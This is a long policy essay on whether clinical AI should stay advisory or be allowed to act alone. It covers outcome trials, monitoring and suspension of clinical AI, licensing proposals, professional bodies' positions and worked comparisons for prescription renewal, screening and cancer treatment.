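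The comparison group is essential, because software that works can appear to be getting worse. Suppose a program warns that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and 40 of them would deteriorate without help. If nurses respond and prevent 20 of those cases, only 20 patients deteriorate, and the program looks half as accurate as before. Poursoltan and colleagues recommend randomising patients where possible, or introducing the software at different sites at different times.

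Outcome studies of this kind are rare. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) linked only 34 of the AI devices on the FDA's list to registered prospective trials. Only three devices had trials or publications that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. Such studies also need more patients than even the Kenyan trial had, so one group of clinics will rarely learn much by itself, and pooling records between organisations raises privacy and technical problems.

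### Handing cases to people

However well the clinics test the software, some patients will not fit its limits. The system should refer these patients to a clinician before the AI acts. Jia and colleagues cite research in which an AI handled the cases it was confident about and left the rest to radiologists. This arrangement improved sensitivity by 2.6% and specificity by 1.0% compared with radiologists working unaided, even though raising one usually lowers the other.

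This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy. Liu and Liu therefore want an independent monitor that can also refer cases, with fixed rules for things a computer can check reliably, such as a missed deadline. They cite PatientAgentBench, a test in which AI agents completed 93% to 100% of their tasks but scored only 32% to 88% on the quality of their triage, or how well they judged how urgently a patient needed care. A clinic that counted only completed tasks would miss poor triage.

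A referral can also fail after the AI has made it. If a message reaches a shared inbox on Friday evening and a nurse clicks "read", the software may record a successful handover even though nobody is caring for the patient. Liu and Liu would count a handover as complete only when a person has confirmed the patient's situation and accepted responsibility.

### Narrowing or stopping the system

Finding errors protects patients only if someone acts on them. *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* recommends deciding in advance which events lead to recalibration, suspension, fresh validation or retirement. These events include safety incidents, worse results in one group of patients, repeated overrides and new versions of the software. The clinics might decide, for instance, that if the system renews a drug even once despite an overdue kidney test, they will suspend automatic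 renewal of that drug until someone has found the cause.

Suspension can be partial. Liu and Liu describe four levels of permission for the AI: acting freely within the agreed limits, acting within tighter limits, only recommending, and leaving everything to people. The AI would drop to a lower level automatically when the conditions for its authority no longer held, and a person would have to restore the higher level. In the meantime, the AI would have to keep track of unfinished tests and other obligations.

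Updates need particular care because an audit of last month's version may not apply to this month's. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing each changed system with the one it would replace, on cases not used during development. They say a hospital should return to the old version if clinical performance falls short, even if the AI judge's scores have improved. A developer who repeatedly keeps whichever version the judge scores highest may be selecting for errors the judge misses.

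The power to suspend the software is also of little use without clinicians to take over. At five minutes each, 1,000 renewals a week would take about 83 hours, more than two full-time jobs. If the clinics have given those clinicians other work, a manager who suspects a problem will be reluctant to turn the software off. Clinics therefore have to spend part of what automation saves on spare capacity.

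### Licensing an AI like a clinician

Several academics want regulators to bring these parts together in a licence. In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025) argue that the FDA's system for medical software suits narrow tools with a defined task, but fits LLMs poorly because the same model can be used for many kinds of work. They propose a framework based on the licensing of clinicians. According to an accompanying editorial by Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, the framework follows the way advanced practitioners are overseen, with more supervision for some tasks than for others.

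Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel set out a more detailed plan in JAMA in April 2026, a few months before Wachter and Emanuel disagreed publicly about autonomous AI. The plan covers AI agents that make care decisions "without per-case clinician review" (the paper's opening, quoted in Hodges, 2026, *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI*). Bergman explained its steps in an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

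The AI would first have to score at least as well as the median recent candidate on all three parts of the US medical licensing examination, and on any relevant specialist examinations. It would then treat a set number of patients under supervision, as a newly qualified doctor does, while clinicians reviewed its cases. If it performed adequately, it would receive a licence for a defined scope in that setting. For example, it might be allowed to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. The licence would last one or two years, with monitoring throughout.

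A new Office of Clinical AI Oversight, within the US Department of Health and Human Services and funded by developer fees, would issue the certificates. States would have to accept its decisions on competence but would still regulate scope of practice and supervision. Hospitals would have to test each system on their own patients and set up procedures for referring cases and reporting harm.

In their editorial, Rittenberg and colleagues welcome the idea of licensing but doubt that it can replace central regulation, because someone still has to assess each model's particular dangers before patients use it. They also question whether bodies like medical boards could acquire the expertise. Frequent updates are a further difficulty, because an AI product's underlying model may change several times during a two-year licence, while a doctor stays much the same.

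### State and federal bills

The Cicero Institute, a policy group, has written a model state bill, *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), that also treats AI as a licensed provider but puts more pressure on the regulator. The bill starts from the view that delay harms patients who already lack care, and that established professions may use safety rules to keep out competitors. It shares most of its text with the *Clinical AI Services Act*, a draft that a member submitted to the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of state legislators.

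| | Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel's plan | The state model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants the licence | A new federal office certifies competence | A state licensing division, with advice from a new board |
| How an AI starts | Examinations, then supervised work | A provisional licence for two years of supervised use |
| What a full licence covers | A defined scope in a particular setting | Practice throughout the state, at a stated level of autonomy |
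| Main deadline | The AI must renew its licence every one or two years | The state must decide within 90 days of a complete application |

As safeguards, the bill would require companies to have the equivalent of malpractice insurance, require that patients know an AI is treating them, and let the state suspend a company's licence. But it also caps some damages during the provisional period and makes general restrictions difficult. Under the ALEC draft, six of the board's nine members must vote for any rule that materially narrows what licensed AI may do. The state must also show substantial evidence of a risk to patients and choose the least restrictive remedy.

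That is a demanding standard for rare harms. The audit figures show that reviewers may need thousands of cases to establish that a serious error happens once in 1,000. Under this rule, the AI could keep its full scope while they collected those cases. The bill's drafters might reply that restricting an AI on weak evidence also harms people, which is true where the alternative is no care at all. A temporary restriction that expires unless evidence supports it would address both concerns better than a two-thirds vote.

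Congress has considered a more direct measure, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025. Bressman and colleagues wrote that the bill would let AI systems prescribe drugs without human sign-off, but thought at the time that independent practice "may still be a stretch".

### Whether examinations predict safe practice

One objection to the federal plan is that an AI can pass examinations and still be unsafe. People who pass them have also spent years training with patients, so a good score is a sign of other abilities, which an AI with the same score may lack. Examination questions also supply the relevant facts and end with one answer, whereas a clinician has to find the facts and follow up with the patient.

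The nearest evidence comes from tests of AI agents. Liu and Liu cite PhysicianBench, a set of 100 long tasks in an electronic health record, on which the best system succeeded 46% of the time. They contrast this result with AMIE's success at planning treatment in simulated visits, but caution that the two aren't directly comparable. Newer models will probably do better on both, but an AI that reasons well about treatment may still fail to carry it out.

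Bergman and his co-authors partly address this by using the examinations only as an entry requirement and then demanding supervised work, but supervised work has the same statistical limits as an audit. If an AI treats 500 patients without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be about 0.6%, or 600 among 100,000 patients a year. Newly qualified doctors also get their licences after a limited number of supervised cases, but a flaw in a licensed AI could affect every clinic that uses it, rather than just one doctor's patients. The licence therefore has to rely heavily on monitoring after it is granted.

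### What hospitals do now

Few hospitals have had to build this kind of oversight yet. PHTI's *Clinical AI Evidence and Policy Requirements for Scaling Adoption* (2026) reports that most products on sale still only assist clinicians or act semi-autonomously. But how hospitals monitor these products gives some idea of how ready they are for more autonomous ones.

A review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the AI after launch, although nearly all had involved doctors in development and testing. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), which summarises the review, concludes that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". That goes further than the evidence, because a hospital may monitor its software without mentioning it in a paper about building it. The sample is also small.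 Even if it were random, which it probably was not, finding none in 12 would be compatible, by the audit formula, with up to 22% of such studies reporting continuing oversight.

*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) finds plenty of theory about governing clinical AI but few working examples. Its own system combines controlled experiments, clinician feedback and technical monitoring, which suggests that continuous oversight is feasible for a hospital willing to pay for it.

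The same paper describes what hospitals have measured when studying AI scribes, which draft notes from conversations with patients. One project followed 20 providers through 8,527 visits and recorded how long documentation took and how burnt out the clinicians felt, but not whether the notes were accurate or complete. A randomised trial with 238 physicians also focused on efficiency. It found occasional inaccuracies in the notes but had no systematic way to characterise or resolve them.

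## Arguments for and against keeping clinical AI advisory for good

Few hospitals can yet oversee an AI that acts alone. This is a good reason to keep most clinical AI advisory for now, but not permanently, because hospitals can learn to oversee it. People who defend advisory AI often conflate two positions. The provisional position is that AI should stay advisory until evidence justifies giving it more authority. The permanent position is that a clinician should decide every case, whatever the evidence shows.

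Suppose several large trials found that patients had fewer deaths and hospital admissions when an AI renewed their prescriptions on its own than when doctors approved each renewal. Someone with the provisional view would then let the AI renew prescriptions, but someone with the permanent view would still refuse, and so needs a reason that doesn't depend on how well the AI performs. Many familiar objections to autonomous AI do depend on its performance. For example, a missing health record or poor results in one group of patients are faults that a developer might fix and a trial could check.

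### What the professional bodies have committed themselves to

The American Medical Association (AMA) and the American College of Physicians insist on a central role for doctors, but their policies mix the two positions.

The American Medical Association's (AMA) firmest wording comes from policies its delegates adopted in June 2026. *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment* says that AI should be an assistive tool and not an autonomous decision-maker, and it mentions no evidence that would change this. However, the AMA's framework for AI agents treats the advisory role as provisional, because it allows these systems to gain clinical authority through evidence.

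In its August framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), the American Medical Association (AMA) lists five "enduring responsibilities" of physicians: to preserve trust through human connection, exercise and promote clinical judgement, lead changes in medical practice, guide the responsible use of technology, and advance the profession. But the AMA also writes that "the objective is not to preserve every task physicians perform today". It wants physicians to help decide which work can move to other staff, patients or technology, and where human oversight "remains essential", which implies that in some places it is not. Physicians who set the limits of a renewal system and audited its work could plausibly claim to meet all five responsibilities without approving any renewals.

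The framework grew out of a meeting in May. The participants' task, according to the agenda (Digital Medicine Society, 2026), was to set out physicians' "enduring, non-delegable responsibilities". They therefore started by assuming that such responsibilities exist.

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, gave Axios a blunter defence of keeping clinical AI advisory, asking whether anyone with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department. Probably few would, but we can infer little from that about who should renew a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. Whyte also doubted that performing a diagnostic test amounts to practising medicine, which he called an art. That may be right as a definition, but a patient benefits from the correct dose whether or not choosing it counts as practising medicine.

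The College's 2024 policy, *Artificial Intelligence in the Provision of Health Care*, comes closer to keeping AI advisory for good. In it, Daneshvar, Pandita and colleagues write that AI should "complement and not supplant" clinicians' decision-making. They concede that AI may sometimes outperform clinicians, but hold that a physician's training and observations must stay central to care. However, they base this on the risk that flawed data can produce flawed advice, and better data would weaken that argument. They also thought it was too early to judge generative AI fully.

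In its ethics paper of August 2026, the College accepted autonomous AI in rare cases, for low-risk and low-complexity decisions, provided that a clinician can always be brought in, according to epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026). This is consistent with its June letter about Utah, which asked for independent evidence before any move to autonomous renewals. The College and Utah therefore disagree partly about whether a renewal is a low-risk decision.

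In October both organisations joined four specialty societies in issuing the *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026). The day before, the US health secretary had praised AI second opinions. In *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*, Littrell (2026) reports the groups' complaint that casting AI as smarter than physicians diminishes physicians' expertise. Doctors may fairly resent the comparison, but whether AI is smarter depends on the task.

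### Someone to answer for the decision

Jolene Ackerson, a consultant and former physician assistant, writes in Advisory Board's *AI and physicians* that when an algorithm is confident and wrong, someone has to answer for the outcome. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) reports the College's similar view that AI cannot be accountable to patients. A patient harmed by a doctor can demand an explanation and an apology from that doctor, but few people would be satisfied with an apology written by software.

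Accountability could be a reason to keep clinical AI advisory for good, since greater accuracy would not make an AI accountable. But a person is normally responsible for a decision only if they understood what they were deciding and could have decided otherwise. A doctor with fifteen seconds per prescription renewal can refuse but has little chance to understand, so the doctor's signature identifies someone to blame who barely made the decision. The Digital Medicine Society's *From Benchmark to Bedside* (2026), a background report for the AMA's May meeting, similarly describes "human in the loop" as a position in a workflow that does not guarantee meaningful oversight.

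The people who set an AI's limits may be better placed to take responsibility for it. A medical director who spends a month choosing 12 drugs and the blood tests each requires understands those choices and can change them. If the rule for one drug is wrong, the director owes the patient an explanation.

Even so, some decisions are so serious that a patient may be owed a person who has thought about their particular case and can defend the choice face to face. A director who wrote a general rule can't do that. The argument is weaker for less serious decisions, since few people would feel wronged if nobody had personally considered their antihistamine.

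Ackerson also defends intuition. More than once in a neurological intensive care unit, Ackerson felt that something was wrong with a patient whose scans and scores showed no change. Ackerson acted on that feeling, and believes that following the data alone would have led to a different outcome. These are claims about accuracy, so evidence can test them. Testing them would require counting the hunches that came to nothing and the patients who deteriorated when no one had a hunch. If intuition catches problems that AI misses, patients in a trial should do better when their clinicians can act on intuition.

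### Patients' values and patients' trust

The right treatment often depends on what a patient cares about. The College holds that AI cannot appreciate an individual patient's values over time, and Daneshvar and colleagues want decisions to follow the patient's values and preferences. They also warn of hidden agendas. For instance, a developer or hospital might set up an AI to leave out a suitable treatment because of its cost.

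But authority over these values belongs to the patient, not the doctor. The argument therefore shows that the patient must approve the treatment, not that a clinician must. In principle, an AI could set out the options, ask what the patient wants and act on the answer. Whether it could do so well is an empirical question. One reason for caution is that wrong LLM explanations have misled laypeople more than physicians, so a patient alone with a persuasive AI may end up choosing what it suggests. A clinician who knows the patient can notice when this happens or when the AI has left out an option.

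Patient trust is harder to use as a reason to keep clinical AI advisory for good. The AMA calls trust the foundation of medical practice, and many patients fear that AI will damage it. But trust can grow with experience. Medical Economics' *Patients trust physicians over AI for diagnosis* (2026) reports that people who are familiar with AI tools are more comfortable with them. Trust can also be misplaced. If patients trust an AI-drafted prescription because they wrongly believe a doctor considered it carefully, preserving that trust means leaving them misinformed.

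### One fault repeated across many patients

A doctor's bad habit harms only that doctor's patients, while a fault in widely used software can harm patients everywhere it is used. This difference doesn't show up in the average error rate. If many doctors each have a 1% chance of making an error in any given case, independently of one another, their errors across 100,000 cases a year will nearly always total close to 1,000. An AI might make far fewer errors in most years, then give the wrong dose to all 10,000 patients with kidney disease after one bad update.

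Having clinicians approve each case helps only if they notice faults and someone connects their reports. But when a fault is rare, even poor review of every case can catch more errors than perfect review of a small sample. Suppose a fault affects 100 of 100,000 patients. Clinicians who review every case and catch only a tenth of these errors will still catch about ten. Auditors who review a random 1% of cases perfectly have a 37% chance of finding none.

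However, if the clinicians also wrongly reject 1% of the AI's correct decisions, the ten useful rejections will be mixed in with about 1,000 mistaken ones, and perhaps nobody will spot the pattern. A hospital could search directly for patients with unusual combinations of conditions, release updates gradually, or use more than one AI. Unlike a doctor's bad habit, a software fault can be fixed everywhere with a single correction. The danger of repeated failures is a strong reason to monitor the AI and expand its use slowly, but it would justify having clinicians approve every case forever only if no other arrangement could find such faults equally well.

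### The difficulty of going back

A clinic that hands its renewals to software will give the staff other work. Its doctors will get less practice, and insurers may stop paying for review time. If delegation turns out badly five years later, the clinic can't reverse it in a week, but a clinic that wrongly kept its AI advisory can delegate the work next year.

This asymmetry favours starting with work that people could take back. But advisory AI has part of the same problem, because clinicians who rely on advice also get less practice. The American College of Physicians' *ACP Recommends AI Tech Should Augment Physician Decision-Making, Not Replace It* (2024) accordingly says physicians must remain able to decide independently if AI support becomes unavailable, even though it recommends only a supportive role for AI. Waiting also causes irreversible harm, because a clinic that changes its policy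 next year cannot undo a stroke that a patient has this year for want of treatment.

### What delegation could add

If an AI alone becomes more accurate than the clinicians who check it, as Emanuel and his co-authors expect for some work, keeping it advisory will harm some patients. If review caused one additional serious error per 1,000 decisions, for example, 100 patients would suffer over 100,000 decisions. Someone might accept that harm for the sake of accountability, but a person who wants AI to stay advisory whatever the evidence shows would have to accept harm to 1,000 patients as well. For most clinical tasks this harm is still hypothetical, since few trials have measured what happens to patients when an AI acts alone.

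Bergman, who with Wachter and Emanuel proposed a federal licence for clinical AI, argues that an advisory AI cannot expand access to care beyond the supply of clinicians, because each patient still needs one. This argument does not require AI to be better than doctors.

The size of the effect depends on how long clinicians spend on each patient. Take a doctor with 30 hours a week for appointments.

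| How the doctor works | Patients per week if the AI can handle everyone | Patients per week if 28% still need a full appointment |
|---|---|---|
| Sees every patient for 15 minutes | 120 | 120 |
| Reviews the AI's plan for 5 minutes | 360 | About 230 |
| Audits one AI decision in ten for 5 minutes | 3,600 | About 395 |

In the middle column, delegation lets the doctor cover ten times as many patients as advisory AI. In the last column, which uses the share of requests that Doctronic's AI in Utah sent to a physician, delegation covers only about 70% more. The doctor's time goes mainly to referred patients, so an AI that refers many people will not relieve a severe shortage. Blood tests and operations also still need staff.

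Even so, Bergman's point holds, and the College's ethics paper unintentionally strengthens it. The College wants physicians to spend the time AI saves on longer visits, and warns against expecting them to see more people. Longer visits would help patients who already have a doctor but do nothing for people without one.

Another argument for delegation is that it can be more honest. If a doctor approves a drafted prescription in a few seconds, the patient may reasonably but wrongly believe that the doctor chose it. Patients care about this. In a December 2019 survey of 926 people, cited by Daneshvar and colleagues, 95.7% thought it important to be told if AI had played a big role in their diagnosis or treatment, and 86.5% if it had played a small one. *Patients want a say over AI in their care*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports that 81% of respondents to a 2026 Pew Research Center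 survey wanted their provider to tell them when AI analyses scans or makes diagnoses.

A clinic could meet this objection without delegating decisions to AI, either by giving doctors enough time to review its advice properly or by telling patients how brief the review was. A clinic that does delegate decisions can also mislead patients if it doesn't tell them. Honesty with patients is therefore a reason to avoid nominal review, but a reason to reject advisory AI only where a clinic can't afford proper review.

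### What patients and doctors say they want

Surveys show broad support for human involvement, but the wording often leaves open what the human would do.

The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults from 22 to 28 June for *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026). Respondents were generally open to AI doing administrative and medical tasks but largely did not want it to work without human oversight. About 47% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and doctors, and 10% expected it to improve it. That pessimism concerns AI in general, so it counts against advisory AI as well. Sixty per cent would feel uncomfortable if their provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment, according to *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), a local news report.

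Reports of this survey differ on how much human oversight reassures people. Pew's summary includes diagnosis among the tasks for which Americans are open to AI, but Heath (2026), in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools*, writes that respondents were not comfortable with AI diagnosing conditions even with a human involved.

A Gallup poll from November 2026 seems more favourable. *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that more than half of US adults would accept AI diagnoses and treatment choices if a clinician can check and reverse them. Patients were also more open to this than providers assumed. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) adds that patients were more comfortable with it than doctors were.

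The condition that a clinician "can" review a decision leaves open whether the review must happen before the patient is treated. A doctor who approves every renewal meets the condition, and arguably so does one who can reverse an AI's renewal the next day. Some people in Gallup's majority may therefore accept an AI acting without prior approval, while others would be shocked to learn that no clinician had reviewed the decision.

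Doctors appear far more united. Sermo, an online network for physicians, found that none of those it surveyed wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without physician oversight. Ninety-nine per cent wanted physicians to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations, and 92% thought AI's greatest value lay in reducing administrative work. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*, which reports these results, doesn't give the number of physicians surveyed or the exact questions.

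Even if physicians unanimously reject AI "without physician oversight", they could still accept an AI whose work physicians audit. The question about final authority concerns AI-assisted recommendations, so it assumes that the AI only recommends. Physicians know better than most people what review involves, but they also have income and status at stake, just as the Khoslas have investments at stake.

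Physicians oppose autonomous AI, but most see benefits in using AI. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covered 1,692 physicians in January and February, and more than three quarters said AI gave them an advantage in caring for patients. However, 88% were at least mildly concerned about losing skills, and advisory AI can also cause skill loss.

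Patients' preferences can settle some practical questions. If most patients want to know when AI is involved, clinics have a good reason to tell them. If many want a human, a service that offers none will lose them, and a patient's refusal of AI treatment should be respected even if the AI is excellent. But a poll can't measure how many errors a reviewing doctor catches. People who ask for human review presumably expect it to work, and they might answer differently if asked about a doctor with fifteen seconds per case. A majority's discomfort also doesn't justify denying AI care to an informed adult who prefers it to a three-month wait.

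### Economy class, or no seat at all

Wachter worries that AI-only care could become an "economy class" of medicine for people who can't afford to see a doctor. The counterargument is that some patients already lack a doctor. For the many adults in Utah without a primary care provider, the realistic alternative to AI may be going without the drug.

For some patients, the alternative to a licensed AI service may be an ordinary chatbot. PBS reports that younger and lower-income adults have used AI to fill gaps in their care. One user, an assistant principal who sometimes works 70 hours a week, asks ChatGPT or Copilot whether an ailment justifies taking time off for an appointment. In a survey by West Health and Gallup, 11% of people who had recently used AI for health information said it had recommended something they believed was unsafe. A licensed AI service with fixed limits, audits and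 a route to a doctor might be safer than the chatbots these patients already use.

Both sides can be right, because delegated AI can provide care to people who have no doctor and also replace the doctors that other people have. Imagine a town of 1,000 people, 300 of whom have no doctor. An AI service would probably improve care for those 300. If the local insurer then moves 400 of the other 700 to the same service to save money, those 400 lose their doctors, and they will be worse off if the AI is less accurate or if they valued being known by someone. A rule that AI must stay advisory protects the 400 but denies the 300 the service, while unrestricted delegation may help the 300 and harm the 400. The state could instead allow the service, require insurers to keep paying for doctors, and check the results separately for poorer patients.

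Poorer patients would also bear more of the risk if companies tested new systems mainly on them. In the 2019 survey cited by Daneshvar and colleagues, respondents from racial and ethnic minority groups were more likely than white respondents to be very concerned about misdiagnosis, loss of privacy, less time with clinicians and higher costs. But according to epocrates, the College's ethics paper warns that withholding AI from certain groups can create a feedback loop that makes it work worse for them.

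If AI became clearly more accurate than doctors, wealthier patients who paid for human attention might get slightly worse decisions than poorer patients who relied on AI. But wealthier patients could presumably afford both, so the inequality would remain in a different form.

### Three tasks

Each of these arguments is stronger in some areas of medicine than in others. The table shows roughly how strong each one is for three tasks, with the arguments for advisory AI first.

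| Argument | Renewing a stable prescription | Reading a screening image | Choosing treatment in advanced cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Weak: the people who set the limits can answer for them | Moderate: the screening programme can answer for its overall results, but a missed cancer is grave | Strong: the patient may be owed a person's own judgement |
| Patients' values | Weak while nothing has changed | Weak for the reading itself | Very strong |
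| Trust | Moderate | Moderate | Strong |
| Repeated failures | Strong: one bad rule affects everyone on the drug | Strong: misses may take years to appear | Moderate: fewer patients, but graver errors |
| Difficulty of going back | Moderate: mainly a matter of staffing | Strong: readers need constant practice | Strong |
| Accuracy of AI alone | Unproven | Promising for low-risk images | Hard even to define |
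| Access | Strong | Strong where radiologists are scarce | Weak: treatment still needs a cancer team |
| Candour | Strong where approval takes seconds | Moderate | Weak if a doctor discusses the choice |

For a stable prescription, the patient and a doctor have already weighed the benefits against the side effects, so renewal mostly requires someone to check that nothing has changed. The main remaining argument for human approval is the risk of repeated failures, which has less force for an antihistamine than for a blood thinner. That argument also depends on evidence, so it supports the provisional position. The case for permanent approval is therefore weak here, unless prescriptions are treated as stable when they are not. A patient whose tablets have begun to cause dizziness, or who would now prefer to stop them, needs a new decision, and the software has to recognise that.

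A screening image contains no information about what the patient wants. The screening programme makes a value judgement when it decides how suspicious an image must be to recall someone. A lower threshold finds more cancers and frightens more healthy people, but the programme can set it publicly for everyone, whether a radiologist or an AI reads the images. The patient is involved later, in deciding whether to have a biopsy. Research reported by Medical Economics found Americans hesitant about AI diagnosing alone but more optimistic about AI that helps clinicians detect cancer. This finding supports keeping radiologists involved for now, particularly on doubtful images, but it doesn't justify making them read every clear image forever.

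Advanced cancer is different because a treatment may have no correct answer apart from the patient's wishes. Suppose one treatment offers 14 months of life, eight of them badly affected by illness and side effects. Another offers ten months, only one of them bad. If a good month counts as 1 and a bad month as *w*, the treatments are worth 6 + 8*w* and 9 + *w*. The longer treatment is better for this patient only if

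6 + 8*w* > 9 + *w*, or *w* > 3/7, about 0.43.

An AI might predict both survival times perfectly and still lack the value of *w*. The patient may not know it before talking the choice through, and it may change after the first bad month or if a grandchild is due in spring. An AI could help with that conversation, and some patients might speak more freely to it than to a doctor. But however good the predictions become, a patient facing this choice has a strong claim to have a person share responsibility for it. That claim does not extend to every task in cancer care, so a patient who insists on a doctor's help in choosing the treatment could still let software schedule the scans.
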